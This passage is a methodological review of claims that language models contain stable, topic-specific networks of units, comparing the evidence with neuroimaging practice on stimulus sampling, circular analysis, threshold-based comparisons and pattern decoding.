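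The usual analysis treats participants as a sample from a larger population, so it allows for other people responding differently, but it doesn't allow for other words producing different responses. In a model with a term for each word, "desk" can have a consistently high response and "spoon" a consistently low one, and the difference between nouns and verbs is tested against that variation. The mixed model described earlier has the same kind of term for each prompt.

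Westfall and colleagues reanalysed several sets of brain data in this way and found that the usual analysis had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200 per cent in most of them. They also examined 100 randomly chosen fMRI experiments and judged that 63 had generalized from a sample of stimuli to a wider category. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, allowing for those differences reduced the standardized effect by an average of 17 per cent with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67 per cent with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants made the problem worse because it reduced the uncertainty about people but not about stimuli.

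In the 2023 study, the ten tokens per prompt act much like extra participants, because they add readings without adding prompts. A single run therefore supports a claim about its ten prompts much more strongly than a claim about paleontology in general.

The repeated runs largely correct this. Westfall and colleagues note that the usual analysis is valid if every participant sees different stimuli, because differences between stimuli then show up as differences between participants. Similarly, when each run uses new prompts, differences between prompts show up as differences between runs. A unit that recurs across several runs has responded to several separate samples of prompts.

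But GPT-4 wrote all of these prompts, so they can't be used to estimate how much the results vary between prompt sources. Textbook headings, exam questions or prompts from another language model might activate different units. Researchers could test this by building a network from each source's prompts and comparing the overlap between sources with the overlap between two runs from the same source. If the two were about equal, using GPT-4 to write the prompts would have little effect on which units are selected.

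*Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* is a recent warning from brain research about such variation. It concerns studies that measure how similarly people's brain activity rises and falls as they watch films in a scanner. Its researchers treated each film as one of a sample, though they had only eight. They found consistent associations with behaviour in a few brain regions, but most effects were specific to a particular film.

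### Stability with more text and larger models

Later researchers have tested the stability of unit sets in larger models, with far more text than ten prompts. The highest overlaps come from grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights for units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs covering 67 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 pairs for each. The sentences in each pair differ as little as possible, as with "these books" and "these book".

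For each phenomenon, the researchers divided the pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences into two halves. In each half, they took the absolute value of every layer's output at the last token and selected the one per cent of units that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, relative to the variation within each group. In GPT2-XL, this meant 768 of 76,800 units. Averaged over the seven models, the two halves shared 63 to 95 per cent of their selected units, depending on the phenomenon. Because the two sets were the same size, these figures are also Dice values. Overlap was somewhat lower when the researchers divided the pairs into five parts.

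They compared these figures with a control that used only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical". Overlap fell to 1.03 per cent, almost exactly the one per cent expected from two random selections. Units selected only because they have large or erratic values would have recurred under the false labels too, so this result addresses the worry about susceptible units.

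The control is less useful for ruling out another problem, although Kryvosheieva and colleagues offer it for that purpose. A computer program built the BLiMP sentences, so both halves may contain the same small difference in wording, such as "this" in one sentence and "these" in the other. Units that respond to that difference would recur with the correct labels but not with random ones. A better check is whether the units generalize to sentences that other researchers collected in other ways. For subject-verb agreement and one other type of construction, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found significant overlap between units selected with BLiMP and those selected with other collections. Nencka and colleagues have no equivalent check for their five topics.

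High overlaps are to be expected here, because each half had 500 pairs, while a run in the 2023 study had ten topic prompts. The two sentences in a pair are also nearly identical, so little besides the grammatical difference could put a unit in the set. Paleontology prompts, by contrast, differ from baseline prompts in almost every word. The grammar results show that sets of units can be very stable when the contrast is narrow and the sample is large, but we can't infer from them how stable the units for a whole academic field would be.

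In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) searched 20 models from four families for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In one target story, a man goes for a run and someone moves his keys while he is out. The matching control stories also involve outdated information, such as a printed bus schedule that is no longer correct, but not anyone's beliefs. The researchers call each collection of target and control stories a localizer.

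They split the stories ten times, each time selecting units using 90 per cent of the stories and testing those units on the remaining 10 per cent. If the units did not distinguish the two kinds of story, about one test in 20 would be significant by chance. At least nine of the ten tests were significant for three of the localizers, and at least eight were significant for two others.

Localizers that used a stricter rule gave weaker results, with five to seven significant tests. Under this rule, the researchers compared every kind of target story with every kind of control story and scored a unit by its smallest difference, so a unit that responded to false beliefs but not to unfulfilled desires would score poorly. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that these selections may contain more noise. When they changed only the rule and kept the same model and stories, the strict and ordinary selections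 shared about half of their units for one localizer and two thirds for another.

This study tests whether the selected units still respond differently to stories that weren't used to select them. They could do so even if another split produced a rather different set, so the test doesn't measure whether the same units come up each time. It also counted a difference in either direction. Like the 2023 study, this one relies on one writer, since GPT-5 wrote the stories for both selection and testing, based on examples from earlier brain experiments. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared GPT-5's stories with the originals, using a numerical representation of their meaning, and found no clear separation except for descriptions of people.

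### Networks found without topic labels

In all of these studies, the researchers decided in advance which texts to contrast. Liu and colleagues, in their 2025 study of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, used independent component analysis, which needs no contrast. Imagine two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a mixture of the voices, and the procedure tries to recover each voice from the two recordings. In general form,

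X = AS

where X contains the recordings, S the hidden signals, and A the weights with which each signal enters each recording. Here the recordings are the units' values from token to token, and each hidden signal is a pattern of activity that many units follow to some degree.

Only X is known, so to find the other two, the procedure assumes that the hidden signals are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about another. A mixture of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do. The procedure therefore removes the correlations between the recordings and searches for combinations of them that look as little like a bell curve as possible. Each combination is an estimate of one hidden signal. The units with large weights for that signal form a network, and the researchers choose the cutoff.

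Liu and colleagues compared their ten templates with networks from 100 further samples of each kind of text. For a match, they required the two networks to share a fifth of their combined units, a Jaccard value of 0.2 (equal to a Dice of 0.33). They chose this threshold because networks above it look reasonably similar by eye. It is lenient compared with the grammar results but far above chance for small networks. In a GPT-2 model they had trained to classify news, the networks contained 15 to 72 of 9,216 units, and two random sets of 72 would share less than one unit on average.

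The total number of matches falls even more steeply with model size than the number of pairings with any matches. Across the four kinds of text, GPT-2 had 2,716 matches, Qwen2.5-3B had 648 and ChatGLM3-6B had only 19. In Qwen2.5-3B, two of the ten templates account for about two thirds of the matches. One of these matched between 55 and 73 times on each kind of text (news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code). The most reproducible network in that model was thus also one of the least specific to a subject, so a high overlap across samples would be poor evidence of specialization there. Liu and colleagues also had no control like the random labels in the grammar study, so some matches may come from units that have large values regardless of the text.

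### Networks in a different trained model

These results don't show whether a second model would develop the same networks. The same research group came closer to answering this in a study meant to detect stolen models. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one language model is a modified copy of another, even if someone has rearranged its weights or changed its size. Since the researchers could not match individual units, they compared how networks in the two models behaved while both models read the same text.

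They gave both models the same ten Wikipedia passages and used a variant of independent component analysis to extract 64 networks from each model. For each network, they averaged the values of its main units at each token to get a curve of its activity through a passage. They then calculated the rank correlation between each curve from one model and each curve from the other, averaged it over the passages, and took the highest of the 4,096 results as the score. A score of 1 means that at least one pair of networks, one from each model, always rises and falls together.

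The networks were still recognizable after further training. Meta's LLaMA2-7B and the chat version made from it scored 0.95. The chat version scored 0.83 against Llemma, a mathematics model that other researchers made by training LLaMA2 on another 700 billion tokens. But it scored only 0.30 against Amber and 0.21 against OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture but were trained from scratch on other data.

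Even those low scores are the highest from 4,096 pairings, so the typical pair of networks must have corresponded less. The high scores can also overstate how similar the models are, since a score of 0.95 requires only one well-matched pair, and the other 63 networks in each model could differ. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of training data and random starting weights, because Amber and OpenLLaMA differ from LLaMA2 in both.

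Scores between models of different sizes are more suggestive. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.54 against the 3-billion version and 0.46 against the 1.5-billion version, but 0.38 against LLaMA3-8B and 0.26 against GLM4-9B, which come from other companies. Models of different sizes can't have the same weights, so the higher scores within the Qwen family probably come from similar data and training methods. If that is right, a second Galactica-125M trained on the same scientific papers might develop networks that partly match the first model's. But Liu and colleagues used general encyclopedia text and did not look for topics, so a network that matches between two models may be unrelated to a field such as paleontology.

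## Comparisons between topics within one run

A unit can recur in every paleontology run without being specific to paleontology. Nencka and colleagues looked for specificity by comparing the units active for different topics in a single run. The conclusions this comparison can support depend on how strictly we define "specific".

### Degrees of specificity

An active unit is responsive to its topic, because it distinguishes that topic from the baseline. A unit is selective for paleontology if it responds more to paleontology than to each of the other topics, and exclusive to paleontology if it responds only to paleontology. The networks for several topics are disjoint if no unit belongs to more than one of them, so every active unit must be exclusive to one topic.

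The table shows three invented units. Each number is how far a unit's average on a topic rises above that unit's baseline average, on an arbitrary scale.

| Unit | Paleontology | Archeology | Pathology | Political science | What holds for paleontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | Responsive |
| B | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Responsive and selective |
| C | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Responsive, selective and exclusive |

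Unit A might track academic prose. It responds to paleontology but slightly more to pathology, so it is neither selective nor exclusive. It also belongs to all four networks, and a single shared unit means they are not disjoint. Unit B might track digging, and unit C might track fossils. A researcher who ran only the paleontology experiment could not distinguish the three units.

A unit can be selective without being responsive. If its value stays at baseline for paleontology and falls for every other topic, it distinguishes paleontology prompts from the others but is not part of the paleontology network.

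Nencka and colleagues call their networks "distinct" but "overlapping", and "preferentially responsive" to the five topics. "Preferentially" suggests selectivity, but their regression only tests whether a unit is responsive. Their evidence for anything beyond responsiveness comes from comparing the lists of active units.

### The overlap between topics

The researchers drew Venn diagrams of the units active in each experiment for one example run. They describe the overlap between topics as "some, but not much". Medical imaging and pathology shared the most units. Paleontology and archeology also shared more units than dissimilar fields such as political science and paleontology. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's representations of related fields overlap.

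The comparison of these overlaps did not adjust for network size, although larger networks share more units by chance. If medical imaging and pathology activated the most units, they could share the most units without being closer in content than other pairs of topics.

There are also only five topics. Suppose the two related pairs had the two largest overlaps of all ten pairs. If we randomly shuffled the five topic names among the five networks, the related pairs would still have the two largest overlaps in one shuffle out of 15, on average. We would expect this pattern if the networks depend on subject matter, but a single run with five topics can't provide strong evidence that they do. Finding the same order in the other four runs would help show that it doesn't depend on one set of prompts, though it would not add any topics.

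### Separate networks or gradual differences

The threshold could produce the circles in the Venn diagrams even if the model has no distinct parts for pathology, for medical imaging or for both. Each unit might respond to a mixture of things, such as tumours, cameras and Latin names, and its value might rise gradually as a prompt contains more of them. Pathology prompts share more of this content with medical imaging prompts than with political science prompts, so more units would pass the threshold for both medical topics.

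The overlap in units between languages is a matter of degree. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, whose grammar study found very stable sets of units, also tested whether a model uses the same units in different languages for subject-verb agreement, the rule behind "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". In Gemma, a multilingual model from Google, they selected the one per cent of units that responded most in each language. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72 per cent of these units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Across 1,586 pairs drawn from 57 languages, those with more similar grammar tended to share more units.

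However, that result doesn't rule out distinct parts. If the model had a separate set of units for each rule, similar languages would still share more units because they have more rules in common. Likewise, medical imaging and pathology could share one set of units for cancer and another for patients.

A plot of every unit's response to pathology against its response to medical imaging would be more informative than a Venn diagram. If the model has distinct parts, the units should form clumps, with some responding only to pathology, some only to imaging and some to both. If the differences are gradual, the units should form a single cloud with no gaps. Both patterns could produce the same Venn diagram, because it shows only which side of the threshold each unit is on.

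Whether the units form separate clusters or a continuous spread matters for the proposal to cut a model down to one topic's network. Gaps between clusters would provide a natural place to cut, but without them the choice of threshold determines what gets removed.

### The problem with comparing lists

Comparing lists of active units also involves a well-known statistical error. Suppose a unit's average is 6.5 standard errors above the baseline for pathology and 6.0 for medical imaging. The threshold is about 6.3, so the unit is counted in the pathology network but not the imaging network, and it appears specific to pathology in the Venn diagram.

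To find out whether the unit really responds more to pathology, we have to test the difference between the two responses. If the two experiments are independent and equally precise, the difference has a standard error √2 times as large as that of each response:

z = (6.5 − 6.0) / √2 ≈ 0.35

A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 72 per cent of the time if the unit responded equally to both topics.

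Andrew Gelman's blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* gives an example with a larger gap. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is statistically significant and the second is clearly not, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of about 14, which could easily be chance. A later post on the same blog, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), makes the same point with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. The two results are only about 1.5 standard errors apart, even before multiplying the standard error by √2 to account for the uncertainty in both, though most researchers would dismiss the first and regard the second as strong evidence.

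The error is common in brain research. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 papers from five leading journals. The error was possible in 157 of them, and 79 of those contained it at least once. They judged that a proper test would have supported the original claim in about a third of those 79. In the rest, the error may have had serious consequences.

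They warn that brain maps are especially likely to mislead. If a map shows the hippocampus as active in younger adults but not in older ones, readers will conclude that it is more active in the young, although no one has compared the two groups directly. If only the insula passes the threshold for activation during moral dilemmas, that doesn't show that it is uniquely involved in moral judgment, because other regions may have narrowly missed the threshold. A Venn diagram of active units can lead readers to make the same mistake about thousands of units at once.

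The strict threshold makes the problem worse. A unit that barely qualifies for pathology has a response of 6.3 standard errors. Even by the lenient standard of p < 0.05 for a single test, its response to medical imaging would have to be below about 3.5 to count as different. Every such unit with an imaging response between 3.5 and 6.3 would therefore look exclusive to pathology without good evidence that it responds more to pathology than to imaging. To meet the study's own threshold for a difference, the unit's response to imaging would have to be negative, at −2.6 standard errors or lower.

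The lists can't show that any particular unit is selective or exclusive, but they are better evidence about whole networks. Borderline units also reduce the overlap between runs on the same topic, so they alone can't explain why different topics overlap so much less.

### A separate baseline for each topic

The comparison with repeated runs would be cleaner if every experiment had used the same baseline. Nencka and colleagues compared medical imaging with baseline set 2 and pathology with baseline set 5, so two things change between the experiments. Writing each average as a letter, the difference between the two responses is

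(P − B₅) − (M − B₂) = (P − M) − (B₅ − B₂)

P and M are a unit's averages for pathology and medical imaging, and B₅ and B₂ are its averages for the two baseline sets. The difference of interest is P − M. B₅ − B₂ depends on what GPT-4 happened to put in the baseline sets, and a reader can't separate the two differences using the lists.

Since each topic kept its own set from run to run, this design favours the researchers' conclusion.

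The low count in the comparison of baseline sets 1 and 2 is only partly reassuring, because it covers one of the ten possible pairs among the five sets used with topics. The count also misses smaller differences. A unit that differed by three standard errors between two baseline sets would count as inactive in a comparison of those sets, but the same difference could move it from 5 to 8 standard errors in a topic experiment. The unequal baselines probably change the status of some units near the threshold, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gap between topics.

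### Testing selectivity directly

One solution is to use the same baseline prompts for all five topics. This removes B₅ − B₂ but introduces a smaller error, because a unit whose value happens to be low on the shared baseline will seem to respond to every topic. If tokens are independent, then with 110 baseline tokens and 100 tokens per topic, the chance errors for two topics would have a correlation of about 0.48, and their networks would overlap more than they should.

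A better solution is to leave the baseline out and compare pathology prompts directly with medical imaging prompts. This is also more precise. For a unit with standard deviation s, the difference between two responses that each have their own baseline has a standard error of

√2 × 0.138s ≈ 0.195s

A direct comparison of 100 pathology tokens with 100 imaging tokens has a standard error of

s × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.141s

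which is 28 per cent smaller. Since the model itself doesn't change between experiments, the original recordings would be enough for this analysis.

The tests show whether two topics differ, but a researcher also needs to know by how much. A selectivity index could compare a unit's average for one topic with its highest average among the other four:

selectivity = (average for the topic − highest average among the other topics) / s

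Here s is the standard deviation between prompts on the same topic, with each prompt counted once. The index is positive only if the unit has a higher average for the chosen topic than for every other topic. In the invented table, unit A would have a negative index for paleontology, while B and C would have positive ones. If a unit's values fall for the chosen topic, the analyst can reverse their signs before computing the index.

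The analyst should use some prompts to choose each unit's preferred topic and different prompts to calculate the index. If a unit has no preference, one of its five topic averages will still be the highest by chance. With ten prompts per topic, the index for that topic will average about 0.2. On new prompts, it will average about −0.3, because the chosen topic no longer has an advantage and is still compared with the highest of the other four. Nencka and colleagues could have used two runs to choose the topics and the other three to measure selectivity.

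### Kinds of grammar that share units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared lists, but their design avoids some of these problems. Their lists for different grammatical phenomena were all the same length, so none could overlap more just by being longer, and the ungrammatical sentences served as a closely matched baseline for each phenomenon. The one per cent cut-off was still arbitrary, but the main patterns held at 0.5 and 5 per cent.

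The study tested whether phenomena that linguists group together also share units in a model. Averaged over the seven models, the overlap between pairs of phenomena ranged from 0.05 per cent of their units to 86 per cent, compared with the one per cent expected by chance. No unit in any model was on the list for all 67 phenomena, though one unit in Gemma was on 52 of the lists. The study therefore found no unit that handles grammar in general, but it did find many that were listed for several phenomena.

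The most coherent groups all involved agreement, in which one word changes form to match another. Examples are "these books" (determiner and noun), "the dogs bark" (subject and verb), and "Anna hurt herself" (a pronoun and the person it refers to, called anaphor agreement).

| Kind of agreement | Average overlap between phenomena of that kind |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 69% |
| Subject and verb | 40% |
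| Anaphor | 23% |

Pairs of phenomena from two different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units, while pairs that combined agreement with another grammatical phenomenon shared 6 to 8 per cent. The researchers conclude that agreement is a meaningful category in the models as well as in linguistic theory.

As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues changed the meaning of correct sentences but not their grammar, by replacing nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, and selected the units that responded. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent. They point out that this is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, but the lowest of those figures is only 15 per cent, and 13 per cent is higher than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar. Some of the units shared by different kinds of agreement may therefore respond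 to a change of word, whether or not it breaks a rule.

Phenomena in other textbook categories shared few units with one another. For example, each phenomenon involving quantifiers, which are words such as "every" and "some", had its own stable set of units, but these sets overlapped little. So we can't assume that a category people find natural, such as medicine, corresponds to a set of units in the model. Medical imaging and pathology share units, but a third medical field might share much less with either.

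### Experts and topics

Some larger models have separate parts that could specialize by topic. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer that uses this design contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, has 32 experts per layer and uses four for each token. The term "expert" suggests that one might handle medicine and another law. Galactica-125M has no experts, so every token passes through all of its feed-forward neurons.

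Early findings about these experts conflicted. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that Mixtral's developers saw no obvious relation between a text's topic and the experts that the router selected. Researchers working on another model, OLMoE, found experts that the router selected more often for text from certain domains. Others found that the router's choices depended mainly on the current token, whatever the topic.

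Lasy and colleagues think that each expert handles a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated subjects. They argue that subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. They also point out that training usually penalizes a model for overusing some experts, so the router has to spread tokens from one text over many experts, even if the whole text is about medicine.

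To test whether each expert had a single subject, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that re-expresses a model's values as many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features should all fall into one group if the expert had a single subject, and into about 17 if they were a random selection. The average was 11.3 groups per expert for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, each measured in one late layer. One expert responded both to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

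These experts clearly don't each have one narrow subject. But requiring all 20 features to fall into one group is a strict test of specialization, since a field as broad as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 groups. The averages are also well below 17, so an expert's subjects are somewhat more related than a random collection.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports evidence of narrow specialization in OLMoE as well. In the late layers, experts looked far more specialized when the analysis used fine categories than when it used ten broad ones. Some had precise functions, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language that can appear in text on any technical subject.

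The reports may conflict because the specialization occurs inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined individual neurons in six models. They used nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of multiple-choice questions and one of other text, and the ninth group was computer code. For each group, they scored every neuron by how much it contributed to its layer's output and selected the top 6.25 per cent in each layer.

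Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent, still well above the 6.25 per cent expected by chance. This is the same pattern that Nencka and colleagues reported, in much larger models and with 64 documents per sample instead of ten prompts. Zhou and colleagues also used no baseline, so unequal baselines can't explain the gap. Most of it remained when they counted only tokens that appeared in all nine groups.

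Some experts contained more than their share of the neurons selected for medicine alone, and the router tended to send medical text to those experts. The same experts also contained neurons for other domains, so no expert was devoted to medicine. Two domains that used the same expert often relied on different neurons within it.

The share of a topic's neurons that appear exclusive to it depends heavily on the cut-off, so a figure such as a quarter or a half means little unless the cut-off is given. When Zhou and colleagues selected the top one per cent of neurons, 47 to 64 per cent of those on a typical list appeared on no other list. With the top 12.5 per cent, this fell to between 19 and 25 per cent. Longer lists overlap more by chance, so some decline is inevitable. For nine random lists, the exclusive share would fall from 92 to 34 per cent.

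The measure of selectivity is more informative because it was checked on separate text. Between 10 and 24 per cent of all neurons scored at least twice as high for one group as for any other. On new documents, 75 to 85 per cent of these neurons still scored highest for the same group, compared with about 11 per cent if the highest-scoring group were random. The measure may miss some neurons that respond mainly to one subject, since a neuron that responds equally to both kinds of medical text would fail the twofold test.

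In five of the six models, the two medical groups shared more neurons than any other pair, between 41 and 52 per cent. The pair resembles medical imaging and pathology in the 2023 study, but its two groups cover the same broad subject in different formats. Prompts on either of those fields would count as medicine here, so these results don't show whether a large model uses different neurons for such closely related fields.

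## Predicting the topic of a held-out run

If paleontology has its own units, a researcher should be able to tell from the units active in a new run whether the prompts were about paleontology. Nencka and colleagues tested this in their third comparison by choosing each topic's units from four runs and using them to identify the topics in the fifth.

### Why the test run has to be separate

Suppose the paleontology template had instead included every unit that was active in at least three of all five runs. On average over those runs, at least 60 per cent of the template would be active, because each unit in it is active in at least three of the five. This would be true even if units became active at random and the model contained nothing about fossils.

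Using the same data to select units and to test them is called circular analysis, or double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) shows how much this can distort a result. The researchers recorded brain activity while people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the recordings to select voxels whose response differed between conditions. They then learned the average pattern for each condition from the odd-numbered runs and tested those patterns on the even-numbered runs. They could identify both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with more than 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

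They then replaced the recordings with random numbers and got equivalent results, because before dividing the runs they had already picked voxels that happened to behave consistently in both halves. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy also fell to chance for the judgement, but for the kind of object it fell to about 75 per cent and remained statistically significant.

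A strict threshold doesn't prevent this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels by comparing A with D, properly correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. The region responded significantly more to A in 20 of 100 simulations, when about five would be expected. Noise had raised the response to A in some voxels at the edge of the region, which pushed them over the threshold. The same presumably happens to units that barely pass in the 2023 study, so they will tend to respond less strongly in the next run than in the run used to select them.

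Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow that the main claims of those papers may still be right, since the distortion may have been small or the claims may have rested on other evidence. Nencka and colleagues avoided circular analysis by leaving the test run out when they made their templates.

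### An older version of the test

Brain researchers had been identifying stimuli in a similar way for two decades. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) scanned six people who looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense patterns. The researchers split each person's twelve runs into odd and even halves. In an area on the underside of the brain that helps people recognize objects, they measured how strongly each voxel responded to each category in each half, compared with its average over all categories.

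They then correlated the patterns from the two halves. If the even-run pattern for chairs was more similar to the odd-run pattern for chairs than to the odd-run pattern for shoes, they counted the identification as correct. Identification was correct in 96 per cent of these comparisons between two categories. When the correct category had to match better than all seven others, accuracy was 83 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. Faces, houses and nonsense patterns were always identified, but bottles and scissors only 67 per cent of the time.

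Haxby and colleagues seem to have chosen their voxels with a model fitted to all twelve runs, a kind of selection that Kriegeskorte and colleagues later warned against, so the accuracy may be somewhat too high. Most of it is probably real, because the category result in the later paper held when voxels were selected independently on similar recordings.

### From four runs to one answer

Each template contained the units active for a topic in at least three of the four other runs. Nencka and colleagues scored every held-out experiment against every template:

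share = (template units active in the held-out experiment) / (all units in the template)

Choosing the template with the highest share identified all five topics correctly. The held-out runs also overlapped a good deal with the templates of related fields, such as pathology with medical imaging, and any errors would probably have occurred there. *MVPA-Light* trained a classifier on Haxby's recordings to distinguish all eight categories, and when it misidentified a face, it tended to label it as a cat. Accuracy therefore depends on the alternatives, and a test with five medical fields would be harder than one that includes political science.

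Nencka and colleagues also considered a fixed cutoff, counting a topic as present if at least 70 per cent of its template is active. This would identify four topics but miss political science. They call the cutoff arbitrary and apparently chose it after seeing the shares, so the four correct answers don't test it. Testing it would require another held-out run.

A cutoff is still useful, because picking the topic with the highest share can't produce the answer "none of these". The templates for the two controls were empty, so their shares were undefined and only the five topics could be picked. A held-out experiment on random words, geology or tax law would be assigned to one of the five if it activated any of their template units. This matters for the proposal to monitor a model while people use it, since most of what they ask about will match none of the templates.

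### How much five correct answers can show

If someone guessed each topic independently, the probability of five correct answers would be

(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125

The perfect score is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it is much weaker evidence of how accurate the method is. A method with a true accuracy of p gets all five right with probability p⁵, and 0.55⁵ is about 0.05, so a method that is right only 55 per cent of the time would get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts. This makes 55 per cent the lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the method's accuracy.

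Nencka and colleagues report results for only one held-out run and don't explain how they chose it. They could have held out each of the five runs in turn, as *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* did with the twelve runs in its reanalysis of Haxby's recordings. In the 2023 study, this would have given 25 answers without running the model again, because the researchers already had the lists of active units. If all 25 were correct, the lower limit would rise from 55 to about 89 per cent. That figure slightly overstates the precision, because any two sets of templates would share three runs. The unused GPT-4 prompts would also have been enough for five new runs not used in any template.

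### What the share leaves out

Active units outside the template do not affect the share. A held-out run that activated every unit in the model would therefore score 100 per cent for every topic. A run that activated a random 200,000 of the 259,744 units would score about 77 per cent for each of the five topics, which is above the 70 per cent cutoff.

Taking the highest share avoids part of this problem, because every template is compared with the same active units. But a small template can still beat a large one for the wrong reason. Suppose that a held-out pathology experiment activates 20,000 units, and that a small paleontology template consists mostly of units that respond to any scientific text:

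| Template | Units in template | Of these, active in the held-out experiment | Share | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | 12,000 | 10,200 | 85% | 0.64 |
| Paleontology | 300 | 270 | 90% | 0.03 |

The highest share gives paleontology, although that template contains only 270 of the 20,000 active units. Dice gives the right answer. These numbers are invented. In the actual test, the highest share was correct every time, but the topics differed considerably in how many units they activated, so it would have been worth checking that another score gave the same five answers. Haxby's correlations would be a good choice because they don't depend on template size.

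The share is also likely to be higher than the overlap between two ordinary runs, because the three-of-four rule favours the most reliable units. Suppose 10,000 units respond to pathology. In any given run, each unit in one half has a 0.95 probability of passing the threshold, and each unit in the other half has a 0.35 probability. Two runs would then have a Dice overlap of about 79 per cent. The template would include about 4,930 of the reliable units but only about 630 of the unreliable ones, and about 88 per cent of it would be active in the held-out run. This figure is higher only because the rule excludes most of the unreliable units.

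That template would contain only 56 per cent of the units that respond to pathology. The missing units aren't needed to identify the topic, but removing everything outside the template to make a smaller model could do a lot of harm.

False positives in the held-out run don't lower the share either, because hardly any of them are in the template. In the earlier example, where false positives reduced Dice from 0.7 to 0.42, the share would stay at about 70 per cent. The share can therefore identify topics well even when it is a poor measure of how much of a network recurs.

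### Identifying topics that use the same units

A held-out run's topic can be identified from how strongly units respond, even if the topics share the same units. For example, the same 10,000 units in a model could respond to both paleontology and archeology. Half of them might average 8.3 standard errors above baseline for paleontology and 5.3 for archeology. The other half might respond more strongly to archeology, though their response to paleontology is also well above baseline.

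The threshold of 6.3 lies between the two responses. If tokens are independent, a unit passes in about 98 per cent of runs on its preferred topic and 16 per cent of runs on the other. The three comparisons would come out like this:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Dice overlap between two runs on the same topic | 86% |
| Dice overlap between the two topics | 27% |
| Share of the paleontology template active in a new paleontology run | 97% |
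| Share of the paleontology template active in a new archeology run | 17% |

This imaginary model would give the same pattern of results as the 2023 study, even though none of its units is exclusive to either topic. Its networks would recur from run to run, overlap much less between topics, and predict the topic of a new run almost every time.

If the two responses were 12 and 9 standard errors instead, almost every unit would pass the threshold for both topics. The lists of active units would then be nearly identical, so the templates would be useless. Haxby's method could still identify the topic from the strength of the responses.

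Haxby and colleagues concluded that the brain's representations of faces and objects are widely distributed and overlap. When they repeated each comparison between two categories without the voxels that responded most to either one, accuracy fell only from 96 to 94 per cent. They could also distinguish the categories with 93 per cent accuracy using only the voxels that responded most to houses, and with 83 per cent accuracy using only the much smaller region that responded most to faces. Nencka and colleagues could have run a similar test by leaving out the units that respond most to either of two topics and then trying to tell those topics apart.

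Even then, we might not know how the network is organized. Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, trained an artificial network on six categories of photographs from an earlier brain study. Their analysis of the response patterns in one layer gave results consistent with both Haxby's findings and those of another study that contradicted them. If a single network can produce both sets of findings, neither set is enough to show how a network is organized.

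### Stricter tests

The held-out prompts were new, but they had the same writer, language and short form as the prompts used to build the templates, and each topic kept its own baseline set. The test shows that the templates work on new prompts from the same source.

*Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews brain studies that used a more demanding test, in which researchers trained a classifier on recordings from one context and tested it on recordings from another. For example, a classifier that had learned to distinguish animals from tools using responses to their spoken names could also distinguish them using responses to their printed names. In a similar test on an earlier set of recordings, Haxby and colleagues matched responses to photographs of faces, houses and chairs with responses to line drawings of them, and identified the right category in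 96 per cent of comparisons.

Such tests can fail even when the ordinary test succeeds. In one study that Kaplan and colleagues describe, people made the gestures from "rock, paper, scissors" or watched them. Classifiers could identify the gesture from activity in one brain region in both cases, but a classifier trained on making gestures did not work on watching them, or vice versa. The region may contain separate, intermingled groups of neurons for making and watching gestures.

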